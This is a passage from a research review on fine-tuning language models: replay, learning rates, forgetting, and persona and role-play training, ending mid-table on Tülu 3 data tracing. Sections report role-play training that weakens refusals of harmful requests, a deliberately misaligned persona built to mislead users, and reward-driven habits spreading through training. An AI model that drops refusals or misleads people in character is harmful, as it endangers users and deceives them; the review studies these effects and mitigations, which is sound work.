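A 30% share of replay preserved most of the model's ability to follow instructions, but no share preserved all of it. Even training only on the replay data lowered the instruction-following score. When Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-32B on its own answers, the score also fell at every practical learning rate. This is surprising, since training a model on its own answers should, on average, leave it unchanged. Thinking Machines suggests that each batch is a finite sample that never matches the model's probabilities exactly, so training on it changes the model slightly. The remaining answers then come from an earlier version of the model, and the errors accumulate.

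The distillation step avoids this by having the fine-tuned model write new answers throughout training. The original Qwen3-8B scores each token, and the fine-tuned model learns to match the original. This brought instruction following back almost to its original level, and the model kept its company knowledge. The same step might remove a persona, because a persona is a way of answering, and the step trains the model to answer ordinary prompts as the original did.

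Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025), in *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested raw web text as replay for chat models. They trained low-rank adapters on four sizes of Qwen 2.5 Instruct, using 1,000 examples of one task at a time. The five tasks included simplifying text, writing headlines and replying with empathy in a conversation. The table gives the average fall over six benchmarks, in percentage points:

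| Web examples per task example | Replay share | 1.5 billion weights | 14 billion weights | Average of four sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 9.3 | 20.9 | 15.4 |
| 1 | 50% | 2.2 | 8.5 | 5.4 |
| 3 | 75% | 1.8 | 7.4 | 4.6 |
| 7 | 88% | 1.5 | 7.5 | 4.9 |

Adding as many replay examples as new ones removed about two thirds of the forgetting, and adding more reduced it only a little further. Replay hardly impaired learning of the new tasks. Riemer and colleagues tested no replay share between 0 and 50%, so their results don't show whether 1% would have been enough. The replay examples also filled the whole 512-token window, so replay's share of the tokens was probably even higher than its share of the examples.

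Riemer and colleagues got better results by adding a penalty on the *KL divergence* from the original model, which measures how much the fine-tuned model's next-token probabilities differ from the original's. With three web examples per task example and a weak penalty, forgetting fell to 2.0 points and the new tasks improved as much as before. A penalty ten times stronger eliminated the forgetting but also about a third of the improvement. They applied the penalty on the fine-tuning prompts. When training a persona, this would directly resist the change the developer wants, since the penalty grows as the model stops sounding like the default assistant.

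Larger models forgot more in this experiment but less in Bethune and colleagues' runs. One possible reason is that Riemer and colleagues chose a learning rate in preliminary runs on the 3-billion-parameter model and then used it for every size.

Developers of larger models have also used replay to protect chat behaviour. *EVE* (2026) describes a 24-billion-weight version of Mistral Small 3.2 fine-tuned on Earth-science text. A larger share of this text improved Earth-science scores but reduced tool use and structured reasoning. Replay limited these losses, and the developers then averaged the weights of ten runs with different mixtures. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes a model built on Nemotron 3 Super. Its developers mixed part of the original chat training data with answers written by the unmodified model.

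### Learning rate changes the amount of forgetting

The amount of replay a model needs also depends on how aggressively the developer trains it. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B without replay and varied the learning rate and batch size. They tested the model on its new task and on nine kinds of ability it already had, including coding, mathematics and refusing harmful requests.

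On a task that required choosing software tools, two training settings had nearly the same success. The one with a lower learning rate and smaller batches scored 1.03 percentage points lower on the new task but 9.27 points higher on earlier abilities. On chemistry questions, the setting with the best chemistry score beat a more balanced one by 2.2 points but scored 7.1 points lower on earlier abilities. A developer who tunes only for the strongest persona could lose a similar amount of general ability without noticing.

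A gentler setting did not always solve the problem. On questions from the American bar exam, the best balance Joshi and colleagues found raised the legal score by 23.3 points but lowered performance elsewhere by 9.9 points. When they allowed a loss of at most 2 points, the legal score rose by only 7.3.

Most of the forgetting appeared in tests where the model had to write something, such as code, a worked solution or an answer that follows precise instructions. Multiple-choice scores changed much less. A persona experiment that checks general ability only with a multiple-choice test such as MMLU could therefore miss most of the damage.

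Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, fine-tuned four models of 1 billion weights on conversations at different learning rates and compared them at points where the training loss was equal. Models trained at higher rates still did worse on general tests, so the difference isn't simply that they had learned the new data more thoroughly. Their internal activations had also moved further from those of the original model.

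Longer training steps reach a given loss sooner but leave the model further from where it began. Within a single step, the change in the activations grows roughly in proportion to the step's length, while the improvement in the loss has diminishing returns. Suppose a short step improves the loss by 10 units and moves the activations by 1, while a step twice as long improves it by 16 and moves them by 2. Improving the loss by 80 then takes eight short steps, which move the activations by a total of 8, or five long ones, which move them by a total of 10.

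Learning rate is a confounder when experimenters compare mixture shares. If one laboratory finds little loss of general ability with 50% persona data and another finds a large loss with 20%, the second may have trained at a higher learning rate. Mukherjee and colleagues found in their leakage experiments that learning rate also changes how strongly a model adopts a persona, so a fair comparison requires measuring both persona expression and retained ability at several learning rates.

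### Capacity and replay written by the model

Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, studied replay, learning rate and capacity together. To test capacity, they pretrained models with 6 million weights on English and some Spanish, then fine-tuned them on Spanish while penalising changes in their predictions on replay text. A model pretrained on 20 tokens per weight improved at Spanish without getting worse at English. A model pretrained on about 17,000 tokens per weight lost some English with every improvement in Spanish, however the team set the penalty, because it had little unused capacity left and replay does not add capacity.

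Lower learning rates also reduced forgetting when models were compared at the same loss on Spanish, but halving the rate roughly doubled the training time. Below a certain rate, training more slowly did not reduce forgetting any further. Replay let the team train quickly at a high rate without the forgetting this normally causes.

Most developers who fine-tune a released model don't have its pretraining data, so the team also tried replay text that the model wrote itself. They minimised

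L_total = L_new + λ·L_replay,

where L_new is the cross-entropy loss on the new text and λ sets the weight of replay. For L_replay they tried both the cross-entropy loss on the replay text and the KL divergence from the original model. If the original model wrote the replay text, the two push the weights in the same direction on average. The cross-entropy loss is noisier, though, because it treats each sampled token as the only right answer, while the KL divergence uses the original model's probabilities for every possible token.

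They tested these methods on a model with 205 million weights, pretrained on 30 billion tokens of educational web pages and fine-tuned on 10 million tokens of mathematics. With λ = 10, the KL penalty caused the least forgetting, and self-written text worked as well as real pretraining text. The cross-entropy version was only slightly worse. By default, they used one replay sequence for every four new ones, a share of 20%. They also multiplied the replay loss by λ, so replay's influence on the model depended on both the share and λ.

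The most realistic test fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a chat model, on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. To get replay text, the team gave the model only the marker that opens a document. It produced text like its pretraining data, such as the start of a medical abstract, an essay on Cinderella or a Python program. With the KL penalty, replaying either this text or text from another model's public pretraining data almost eliminated forgetting. But when the team trained on the public text with the ordinary cross-entropy loss, the model forgot more than with no replay. Marek and colleagues suggest that the model was learning a second unfamiliar source as well as the Verilog.

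That result conflicts with Riemer and colleagues' finding that ordinary training on substitute web text greatly reduced forgetting. The teams used different models, tasks and benchmarks, and neither tested the other's setup. They also disagree about replaying text the model wrote itself, which Riemer and colleagues found too uniform to help much.

The Llama test measured forgetting with three multiple-choice benchmarks, the kind of test on which scores changed least in Joshi and colleagues' experiments. It also provides little evidence about the default assistant's manner, because the replay text contained documents and programs but no conversations. Replay meant to protect a chat model's manner should probably include ordinary user requests with the original model's answers, as Thinking Machines' did. Those answers would also compete with the persona on ordinary requests, as the benign examples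 in Kaczér and colleagues' experiments did with misalignment. Web pages would probably compete with the persona much less, so a developer who wants the model to talk like a pirate in every conversation but keep its knowledge has a reason to prefer them.

### Replay can improve the new task

Replay can also help a model learn the new material. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, trained 150-million-parameter models on web text and 4 million tokens from a target domain. They kept the total amount of training fixed and varied how much web text they mixed into the final stage. When the target domain was instruction data, the best share of web text reduced the loss as much as 1.87 times as many target tokens would have. For code, which the web text excluded, the figure was only 1.09, and the best share was smaller.

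Replay helped most when pretraining had included none of the target data, and it no longer helped when three quarters of that data had already appeared in pretraining. Kotha and Liang suggest that replay steadies the first few steps of fine-tuning and reduces overfitting to a small dataset. In larger tests with Llama 3.1 8B, replay raised accuracy by up to 4.5 percentage points on navigating websites and up to 2 points on answering questions in Basque.

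A character's dialogue often makes up a small dataset, and text like it is rare in pretraining, so replay might help a model imitate the character's style without memorising individual lines. Nobody has tested this on a persona. Replay also doesn't fully make up for rarity in pretraining. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) reports that models that had seen a specialised domain early in pretraining kept their advantage over models that hadn't, at every replay share tested.

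### When mathematics, code and chat compete

An older experiment shows how the order of training affects the amount of replay needed. Dong, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *How Abilities in Large Language Models are Affected by Supervised Fine-tuning*, fine-tuned LLaMA models with 7, 13 and 33 billion weights on mathematics, code and chat. These were base models with no earlier chat training. The results below are for the smallest one, with chat quality scored out of 10:

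| Fine-tuning data | Grade-school mathematics | Chat quality |
|---|---|---|
| Chat only | 11.1% | 5.88 |
| Mathematics only | 49.1% | 2.53 |
| Mathematics, code and chat together | 47.5% | 5.76 |
| Mathematics and code, then chat | 32.6% | 6.02 |
| The same order, replaying 1/256 of the mathematics and code during chat | 41.9% | 6.08 |

Training on chat data last improved conversation but lost almost a third of the mathematical ability that the shuffled mixture had produced. Replaying 1/256 of the specialised data recovered more than half of that loss without hurting chat quality. Chat quality began to fall when the replayed share was a quarter or more.

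Dong and colleagues also found that the amount of data mattered more than its share of the mixture. Chat ability appeared after about 1,000 examples and then improved slowly. When they kept all the chat data and varied the amount of mathematics and code by a factor of 256, chat quality hardly changed. With small datasets, models trained on all three sources did better at each ability than models trained only on the data for that ability, but with the full datasets the sources interfered with one another.

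Mixture shares may still matter for personas. The team suggests that mathematics problems and chat requests are so different that a model can learn to answer each in its own way. Coding ability depended more on the mixture, probably because the chat data also contained code in a different format. A pirate and a default assistant that answer the same requests overlap far more than these kinds of data do.

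Replay during a later stage may also fail if that stage is harsh enough. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) tested adapters that had learned reasoning from repeated solutions. A small amount of replay protected them during gentle further training. When the later data contained only final answers, reasoning ability fell by 39.6 points with replay and 72.9 without it. A developer who adds a persona and then trains the model on something else may therefore need to replay the persona's data as well as ordinary text.

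## Reports from persona and role-play fine-tuning

People who build persona models usually release one model trained on one mixture, so their reports can't show how behaviour changes with the share of persona data. The reports do cover distinctive voices and characters, which most of the controlled sweeps leave out.

### Models trained on 4chan threads

frzr-labs' *Yotsuba* is a version of Qwen 2.5 7B that its builders trained further on more than 2 million threads from /pol/, 4chan's politics board. They list no other training text, so the board's share was apparently 100%. According to frzr-labs, the model consistently reproduces the board's tone, slang, topics and formatting. It can write a whole thread from scratch or continue one from a user's opening post.

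The builders ran the original model and Yotsuba on 14 benchmarks. The table shows nine of them:

| Benchmark | Qwen 2.5 7B | Yotsuba | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge) | 74.3 | 72.4 | −1.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 80.3 | 78.1 | −2.2 |
| BBH (varied reasoning) | 69.1 | 65.1 | −4.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder knowledge and reasoning) | 48.7 | 44.4 | −4.3 |
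| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 79.8 | 75.9 | −3.9 |
| Minerva Math (competition mathematics) | 36.3 | 27.8 | −8.5 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 56.3 | 48.5 | −7.8 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 36.3 | 37.5 | +1.2 |
| CrowS-Pairs (preference for stereotypes) | 66.5 | 68.9 | +2.4 |

Most of these losses are modest for a model trained only on forum posts. The model lost more on mathematics, where it has to write out a solution, than on most multiple-choice tests, which fits the pattern Joshi and colleagues found. On Minerva Math, it lost almost a quarter of its score. The gain on GPQA is only five or six of the test's 448 questions, so it is probably noise.

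CrowS-Pairs measures how often a model assigns a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to a similar one without the stereotype. Given the board's reputation for racism, a rise of 2.4 points is small. The board's attitudes may appear mostly when the model writes text that looks like a thread, which CrowS-Pairs can't measure because it only compares ready-made sentences. frzr-labs published no test of whether the model answers ordinary questions like a forum poster, so the amount of leakage is unknown.

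frzr-labs suggests that conspiracy theories and satire caused the fall on TruthfulQA. But the same archive of posts seems to have had the opposite effect on an older model. The developer ykilcher, in *GPT-4chan* (2022), trained GPT-J 6B for one epoch on the archive and reports that it then did significantly better on TruthfulQA than the original GPT-J. TruthfulQA rewards a model for not repeating popular misconceptions, and in GPT-J's time larger models often scored lower because they had learned those misconceptions better. Fine-tuning that makes a model less likely to give the popular wrong answer can therefore raise its score without making it more truthful in general.

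Other 4chan models with published scores do little to settle the question. *ChanMalion* averages the weights of a 4chan version of GPT-J with those of Pygmalion-6b, a chat model for role-play. It scored 33.9 on TruthfulQA, below GPT-J's 36.0 on the same leaderboard, but Pygmalion could have cancelled out a gain from the 4chan model. Its MMLU score of 27.3 is barely above guessing, so it is weak evidence of whether the model lost knowledge.

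Two newer models could help separate 4chan's general manner from /pol/'s politics. According to v2ray's *GPT4chan Series Release*, the models, which have 8 and 24 billion parameters, were trained mostly on 2023 posts from boards other than /pol/. The announcement gives no benchmark scores, however.

The most favourable claim about 4chan data comes from SicariusSicariiStuff's *Assistant_Pepe_70B* (2026), an assistant built to be helpful while joking like a forum poster. The builder reports that it scores about 35 for intelligence on the UGI leaderboard, compared with 31 for the Llama model it started from, and sees this as support for using such data. But the builder picked this version from several candidates and doesn't give the share of 4chan posts. A 32-billion-parameter version trained on the same data also failed two trick questions that the 70B model solved. The improvement could come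 from the selection, the rest of the data or the starting model.

A model card like Yotsuba's shows that one model can learn a board's voice when the board's posts make up 100% of the fine-tuning data, and keep most of its general ability. It doesn't show whether a 10% share would have given the same voice, whether the model loses ability steadily as the share grows, or how much of the effect comes from the posts rather than from further training. Bethune and colleagues found that even fine-tuning on ordinary web text slightly raised the loss on other web text, so a useful control would be the same number of training steps on web pages. Some of the lost ability may also come from defects in the data. Many of the threads discuss images that the model never saw, and frzr-labs thinks this makes the model's output less coherent.

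### One blog in a large Tumblr corpus

The blogger nostalgebraist built a bot to imitate nostalgebraist's own Tumblr posts. Over several years, nostalgebraist added more and more text from other blogs, not as an experiment but to make the bot more entertaining for other users, until the original blog was a tiny part of the training data. The bot's voice drifted towards a generic Tumblr style, even when the prompt included nostalgebraist's username. The last few versions had a final training pass on the original blog alone, which nostalgebraist judged to bring the voice much closer to the original again.

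The drift is surprising because, in the Bayes baseline, a cue as specific as a username brings out its source's voice whatever that source's share of the data. nostalgebraist suspects that the starting models, which ranged from GPT-2 to Llama 1 13B, were too weak. They may have learned what Tumblr posts have in common but not what set this blog apart.

The effect of the extra pass is consistent with the fine-tuning experiments in which good examples had a much stronger effect when they came last. But the pass also repeated the blog's text, so the text's order and its share of the training data changed together. The starting model also changed between versions, and classifiers chose each published post from about ten candidates, partly by predicted likes and reblogs. The published posts were therefore a poor sample of the model's usual voice.

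### Which role-play ratios did developers test?

A role-play model has to play whatever character the prompt describes, so its training data covers many characters. In *Beyond Dialogue*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2024) extracted 3,552 dialogues from novels and scripts and mixed them with casual chat. They began with one part role-play to nine parts chat, a ratio from an earlier role-play project, RoleCraft-GLM. Each dialogue also yielded five *alignment tasks*, in which the model reads a dialogue and explains which sentences reveal the character's traits, so they replaced five of the nine parts of chat with these tasks. The final mixture was one part role-play, five parts alignment tasks and four parts chat.

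They also corrected the character descriptions. A character might be bookish and encouraging over a whole novel but show only one of these traits in a given scene, so they removed traits that the scene didn't show. The table gives results for Qwen2-7B-Instruct:

| Fine-tuning data | Role-play : alignment tasks : chat | Dialogues that fit the character | Coherent dialogues | Preferred to GPT-4o by people |
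|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 37.3% | 99.0% | 38.3% |
| Original descriptions | 1:0:9 | 38.0% | 90.0% | 64.0% |
| Corrected descriptions | 1:0:9 | 44.7% | 92.7% | 67.3% |
| Corrected descriptions and alignment tasks | 1:5:4 | 56.3% | 99.0% | 71.0% |

Every mixture had the same total amount of data, with role-play dialogue making up 10% of the examples. The results therefore show that a 10% share can change a model's conversation enough for people to notice, but not whether 5% or 30% would be better. The rest of the mixture also matters. Qwen's coherence fell from 99% to 90% despite the large share of ordinary chat, and replacing part of that chat with alignment tasks restored it. Mistral-Nemo, the other model in the study, became more coherent even with the original 1:9 mixture.

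The rise from 44.7% to 56.3% in the share of dialogues that fit the character probably overstates the value of the alignment tasks. The tasks cover the same five dimensions as the evaluation, and GPT-4o both wrote the training explanations and judged the results. Human preference rose by less than four points at the same step, which could be noise.

Yu and colleagues also replaced one kind of alignment task at a time with chat, which changed the ratio to 1:4:5. The share of dialogues that fit the character dropped to between 44.7% and 50.7%. A dialogue counts only if it passes on all five dimensions, so weakness on one can undo much of the gain. The content of the missing tasks may therefore explain the drop better than the change in ratio.

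Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) used a much larger share of role-play in *RoleMRC*. They combined 24,000 of their own role-play examples with 16,000 from an existing collection called RoleBench and 40,000 general instructions, which they added to limit forgetting. Role-play made up half of the examples and, judging by the published word counts, about 44% of the words in the answers.

Fine-tuning on this mixture raised Llama-3.1-8B's average on nine general benchmarks by 4.1 points and lowered Qwen2.5-7B's by 0.3. Lu and colleagues conclude that their models kept their general abilities. However, they started from base models, and the official chat versions scored 11.8 and 3.6 points above those same base models. The mixture thus preserved what the models had learned in pretraining but added less general skill than the companies' much larger training programmes.

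Lu and colleagues report no run at another ratio or without the general instructions, so the effect of those instructions is unknown. A 50% share is consistent with the replay experiments on chat models, where equal amounts of old and new data removed most of the forgetting. Neither 1:9 nor 1:1 came from a search over role-play shares, so a developer who copies either ratio has no evidence that it is the best choice.

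### Mixing personas into the prompts

Persona training can conflict with accuracy even when every example has the same subject. *PerMix-RLVR* (Oh, Oh and colleagues, 2026) studied this with *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), in which a model writes its own solutions and a program rewards those with the right final answer. Each mathematics problem comes with a randomly chosen persona in the system prompt, such as a teacher or a carpenter, but the reward still depends only on the final answer.

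They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on GSM8K in several ways and tested it under 16 personas that it had not seen in training. MATH500 is a set of harder problems. A separate benchmark, PersonaGym, scores from 1 to 5 how consistently a model stays in character:

| Training | GSM8K, average | MATH500, average | MATH500, worst persona | Persona consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.5% | 42.5% | 28.6% | 3.19 |
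| Supervised, no personas | 75.8% | 34.6% | 30.3% | 2.53 |
| Supervised, persona prompts and plain solutions | 75.2% | 34.2% | 33.0% | 2.88 |
| Supervised, persona prompts and in-character solutions | 78.7% | 37.4% | 24.8% | 3.31 |
| RLVR, no personas | 86.1% | 46.8% | 34.0% | 3.06 |
| RLVR, persona prompts | 86.4% | 47.1% | 41.0% | 3.41 |

Supervised fine-tuning on plain solutions made the model worse at staying in character, even when the prompts contained personas. Fine-tuning on in-character solutions made it better at this but worse at mathematics than before training. RLVR with persona prompts produced the best persona score and the best average accuracy on both tests, although the reward did not favour staying in character.

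Oh and colleagues offer a simple model of why this works. Suppose an answer has a style s, which appears with probability π(s) before training and leads to the right answer with probability μ(s). After training, the probability of that style is proportional to

π(s)·[1 + (e^(1/β) − 1)·μ(s)],

where β is the strength of a penalty for departing from the original model. Suppose a persona prompt makes 80% of answers childlike and 20% plain, and that childlike answers are right 40% of the time and plain ones 60%. If e^(1/β) is 10, training raises overall accuracy from 44% to 89%, but the share of childlike answers falls only from 80% to 74%. A voice that rarely led to right answers would lose much more ground.

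With standard RLVR, the model learns this adjustment only for its default style, and Oh and colleagues argue that it may not carry over to prompts with a persona. They model style and reasoning as separate, though they acknowledge that the two are entangled in practice. The "mix" in the method's name refers to the variety of personas. Every training prompt included a persona, so the experiment doesn't show how many persona prompts a developer needs alongside ordinary ones.

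*PersonaFactory* (Doan, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) varied the user's side of the conversation by rewriting users' messages in the styles of invented people, who might type in lower case, make spelling mistakes or switch languages. A language model then wrote new replies with a description of the user in its system prompt. The stored conversations omit that description, so a model trained on them has to work out from the user's writing how to reply. The full collection has about 1.24 million conversations in 85 languages.

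To see which changes mattered, they fine-tuned the base model Apertus-v1.5-8B on four versions of the same conversations:

| User's messages | Assistant's replies | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | Baseline |
| Original | Rewritten | Separates the effect of new replies |
| Restyled | Original | Instruction following became worse |
| Restyled | Rewritten | Replies adapted more to the user, and general ability matched the baseline except on GSM8K |

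On real users' prompts, judges also preferred the model trained on the full release to the baseline at equal reply length. Changing the prompts without changing the replies was harmful, so prompts and replies in persona data should probably fit each other.

The collection also shows that a nominal share can overstate how much of a dataset has the intended style. A judge found that 96.6% of the rewritten conversations kept the user's original request, but only 67.1% clearly showed the intended style. If the same rate held for synthetic pirate dialogue, only about 20% of a dataset with a nominal 30% pirate share would clearly sound like a pirate.

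### Characters trained from preference pairs and self-reflection

A developer can also train a persona without any existing dialogue. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, start from about ten first-person statements describing a character, such as a willingness to tease people gently. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B to adopt each of 11 personas, including sarcastic, poetic, loving and deliberately misaligned ones. The method has three steps:

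1. A larger model reads the statements and answers a set of prompts in character, while the model under training answers the same prompts in its default voice.
2. Direct preference optimisation trains the model to prefer the in-character answers to its own.
3. The resulting model writes 10,000 reflections on its own character and 2,000 conversations with itself, and supervised fine-tuning trains it on these.

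The new personas did not necessarily change which requests the assistant refused. When a user asked where to buy steroids, the sarcastic Llama joked about Arnold Schwarzenegger and the poetic one described rivers carving stone, but all the personas shown refused to help.

To test how firmly the models held their characters, Maiya and colleagues let the original model answer a question in its default voice and then asked the fine-tuned one to tell them more. A classifier tried to identify the persona from the second answer. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, rose when training included the self-written text:

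| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference pairs only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Preference pairs and self-written text | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

In the theory section's terms, the first answer is evidence for the default assistant, and the extra training made the model give that evidence less weight. But the 12,000 transcripts also increase the total amount of training, and no run in the comparison used an equal amount of other persona data. Maiya and colleagues suggest that later work vary the amount and source of the self-written text.

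General ability was tested for only three personas, all of them about values. It fell little except with the misaligned persona, whose MMLU score on Llama dropped from 67.4% to 53.9%. This persona's statements encourage it to mislead people, so it may be giving wrong answers to questions it could answer correctly. It is unknown whether a mainly stylistic persona, such as the poetic assistant, reduces general ability.

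One result in their table weakens frzr-labs' explanation for Yotsuba's fall on TruthfulQA. Qwen 2.5 7B's score fell from 54.7% to 47.4% after training on the loving persona, which has nothing to do with conspiracy theories. That drop is almost as large as Yotsuba's. The same training barely changed Llama's score and slightly raised Gemma's, so Qwen 2.5 may lose points on this test after many kinds of persona training. The comparison is rough because Yotsuba was trained from the base model and the loving persona from the chat version.

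### Role-play training and refusals

Other role-play training has made models much more likely to comply with harmful requests. In *Beware of Your Po!*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct separately on each of 95 characters from RoleBench. The average refusal rate on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, fell from 98.5% to 74.8%. Role-play scores, which measure word overlap with reference answers, rose from 19.6 to 27.3.

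The drop in refusals depended heavily on the character. The model trained as the film killer Freddy Krueger refused only 23.5% of harmful requests, and the one trained as Gaston, the villain of *Beauty and the Beast*, refused 44.7%. Models trained as Stephen Hawking and Queen Catherine refused 88.9% and 94.0%. Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals by itself, but that doesn't easily explain such a wide range among models trained in the same way. Developers who only want a model to sound like a villain may therefore also make it act somewhat like one.

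Zhao and colleagues tried to limit the damage with a method called SaRFT. They measured how much the likelihood of each training answer rose when the system prompt described the character, and how much it rose when the prompt also included unsafe instructions. If the unsafe prompt gave the larger increase, they counted the answer as risky. By this test, 41% of Gaston's answers were risky, compared with 20% of Hawking's. They still trained the model on all the answers, but with a KL penalty on the risky ones.

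The table averages results over ten characters. The refusal rate combines three sets of harmful requests:

| Training of Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Refusal rate | Role-play score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.1% | 21.5 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 73.0% | 26.6 |
| Penalty on randomly chosen answers | 82.9% | 25.6 |
| Penalty on the risky answers (SaRFT) | 87.1% | 26.9 |

SaRFT recovered about two thirds of the lost refusals. Penalising the same number of randomly chosen answers recovered almost half, and much of the benefit therefore came from the penalty itself rather than from which answers were chosen. The role-play score did not fall, but it measures word overlap, which is a crude measure of voice, and a judge of style might have found that the penalty weakened the character.

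The starting model mattered too. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same ten characters lowered the refusal rate by 22 points for Llama, 13 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 7 for Gemma-2-9B. Each model was trained on a single character's answers with no ordinary data, so the experiment doesn't show how much a smaller share of role-play data would have reduced the harm.

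## Released models whose habits were traced to small parts of their training

Builders of persona models choose a character and train for it, but developers of widely used assistants sometimes find an unintended habit in a finished model and have to search its training for the source.

### Goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how ChatGPT began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in its metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, use of "goblin" rose by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. GPT-5.4 brought a larger increase, mostly among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality. This setting added a system prompt that told the model to be playful and enjoy the strangeness of the world.

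ChatGPT's Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of its responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", so Nerdy responses averaged about 78 times as many mentions as other responses. Part of this difference may come from the users, since people who choose a playful personality may also ask more playful questions. The 2.5% is a share of responses, not of training data. OpenAI gives no figure for how much of the training data came from the Nerdy personality or contained goblins, so this case can't show what share is enough to create such a habit.

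The first cause was a reward rather than a set of examples. OpenAI's reinforcement learning included a score that rewarded answers for fitting the Nerdy personality. In 76.2% of the datasets the company audited, answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" tended to score higher than answers to the same task without those words. If the words had no effect on the score, this would happen in about half of the datasets.

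Even a slight preference of this kind can have a large effect. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, use a standard result about training that maximises a reward r minus a penalty of strength β for departing from the original model. If the original model gives an answer the probability π₀, the best trained model gives it a probability proportional to

π₀·exp(r/β).

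Suppose mentioning a goblin adds 0.2 to an answer's reward and β is 0.05. The odds of a mention then rise by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. A model that mentioned goblins in 0.1% of answers would now mention them in about 5%, even if nobody added goblins to the training data.

### How the habit spread beyond its prompt

OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but mentions of goblins and gremlins rose by nearly the same proportion during training in samples without the prompt. For example, if goblins began in 1% of Nerdy answers and 0.01% of other answers, a tenfold rise would take them to 10% and 0.1%. At such low rates, equal relative increases are approximately equal shifts in log odds. In the formula that Bigelow and colleagues fitted to prompts, this would correspond to a higher starting value and no change in the prompt's effect.

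The released models show a more uneven pattern. PC Gamer, citing OpenAI's chart, reports that between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 mentions rose by 3,881% under the Nerdy personality, 737% under Quirky and 265% under Friendly, and fell under Efficient and Professional. For the default personality, it reports a 64% rise, but *Who Put Goblins into GPT-5.5?* (2026) reports a 3.2% fall. Both figures are far below Nerdy's, so the habit apparently spread less to everyday conversations than to the samples OpenAI tracked in training, perhaps because the two contain different kinds of request.

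OpenAI also describes a loop through which later models could inherit the habit:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a distinctive word.
3. The model uses the word more often in the answers it writes during training.
4. Developers reuse some of those answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning.
5. The next round of training makes the word more likely still.

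In theory, supervised fine-tuning only copies the rate at which goblins appear in its examples. The reward increases that rate, and copying starts the next model at the higher rate. In the invented example, a second round with the same reward would raise the share of answers with goblins from 5% to 75%. Reusing answers could also make the habit appear without the Nerdy system prompt. If developers stored a Nerdy answer without that prompt, the next model would learn it as an ordinary answer. OpenAI does not say whether the stored answers kept their prompts.

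A search of GPT-5.5's supervised fine-tuning data found many examples with goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become tics, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of the creatures in GPT-5.4 fell. GPT-5.5 never had that personality but mentioned them more often than GPT-5.4 did, so the habit could survive without the prompt that had first encouraged it. This doesn't prove that the reused answers were responsible, because GPT-5.5 began training before OpenAI found the cause, and the reward may still have been in place.

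OpenAI then removed the reward and filtered out training examples that contained creature words. It had already trained GPT-5.5, so it added an instruction to Codex, its coding agent, not to talk about certain creatures. Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* lists them, including pigeons.

### Goblins in 5% of the data

Bhalla and colleagues planted a similar habit on purpose, so the share of training data behind it is known. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci, an open collection of supervised examples and preference pairs. They rewrote the answers to 5% of the supervised prompts to mention goblins. For 5% of the preference prompts, they made new pairs that ranked a goblin answer above a neutral one. The resulting model discussed goblins in 50% of its answers to a set of benchmark questions.

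This is one of the few results that connect a known share to the expression rate of a stylistic habit, and the rate (50%) was ten times the share (5%). The ideal model described in the theory section would mention goblins in only 5% of answers if the rewritten prompts were typical of the whole set. Preference training probably explains most of the difference. Every rewritten pair favours the goblin answer, and the other 95% of pairs contain few goblins, so the rewritten pairs provide nearly all the evidence about this habit. If supervised fine-tuning had left the rate at 5%, preference training would have needed to multiply the odds by only 19 to reach 50%.

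The team also used the method to make models more cheerful, formal, overconfident or eager to avoid conflict, and then tried several ways to stop the models from learning these traits. Removing individual words from the training signal worked less well than the other methods, because such broad traits don't depend on particular words. OpenAI's filter for creature words therefore suits a verbal tic, but a similar filter would probably do little to reduce general playfulness.

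### Small datasets inside Tülu 3

The developers of Tülu 3, at the research institute Ai2, released all of its training data, so outsiders can look for the sources of its habits. Murray and colleagues first used an automated search to find faults. A language model wrote prompts with various attributes, a judge scored Tülu 3's answers for a chosen fault, and the search concentrated on the attributes that produced the highest scores. They then traced each fault to the training data in three steps:

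1. A language model describes every training prompt and every training answer in ten short phrases. The phrases about prompts go into 25,000 clusters of similar meaning.
2. For a faulty answer, a judge picks the phrases that best capture the fault, and the tool retrieves the 1,000 most similar phrases about training answers.
3. The tool counts which kinds of prompt came with those answers. The most common kind that also matches the faulty prompt is the suspected trigger.

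The supervised fine-tuning set has about 940,000 examples. The table shows some of the habits the team found and how it tested them:

| Part of the training data | Size | Habit in the finished model | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about who made Tülu 3 | 220 examples (0.02%) | Credits other companies' models to Ai2 | Tracing only |
| Questions about false inventions | About 250 examples (0.03%) | Denies true inventions | Retrained models |
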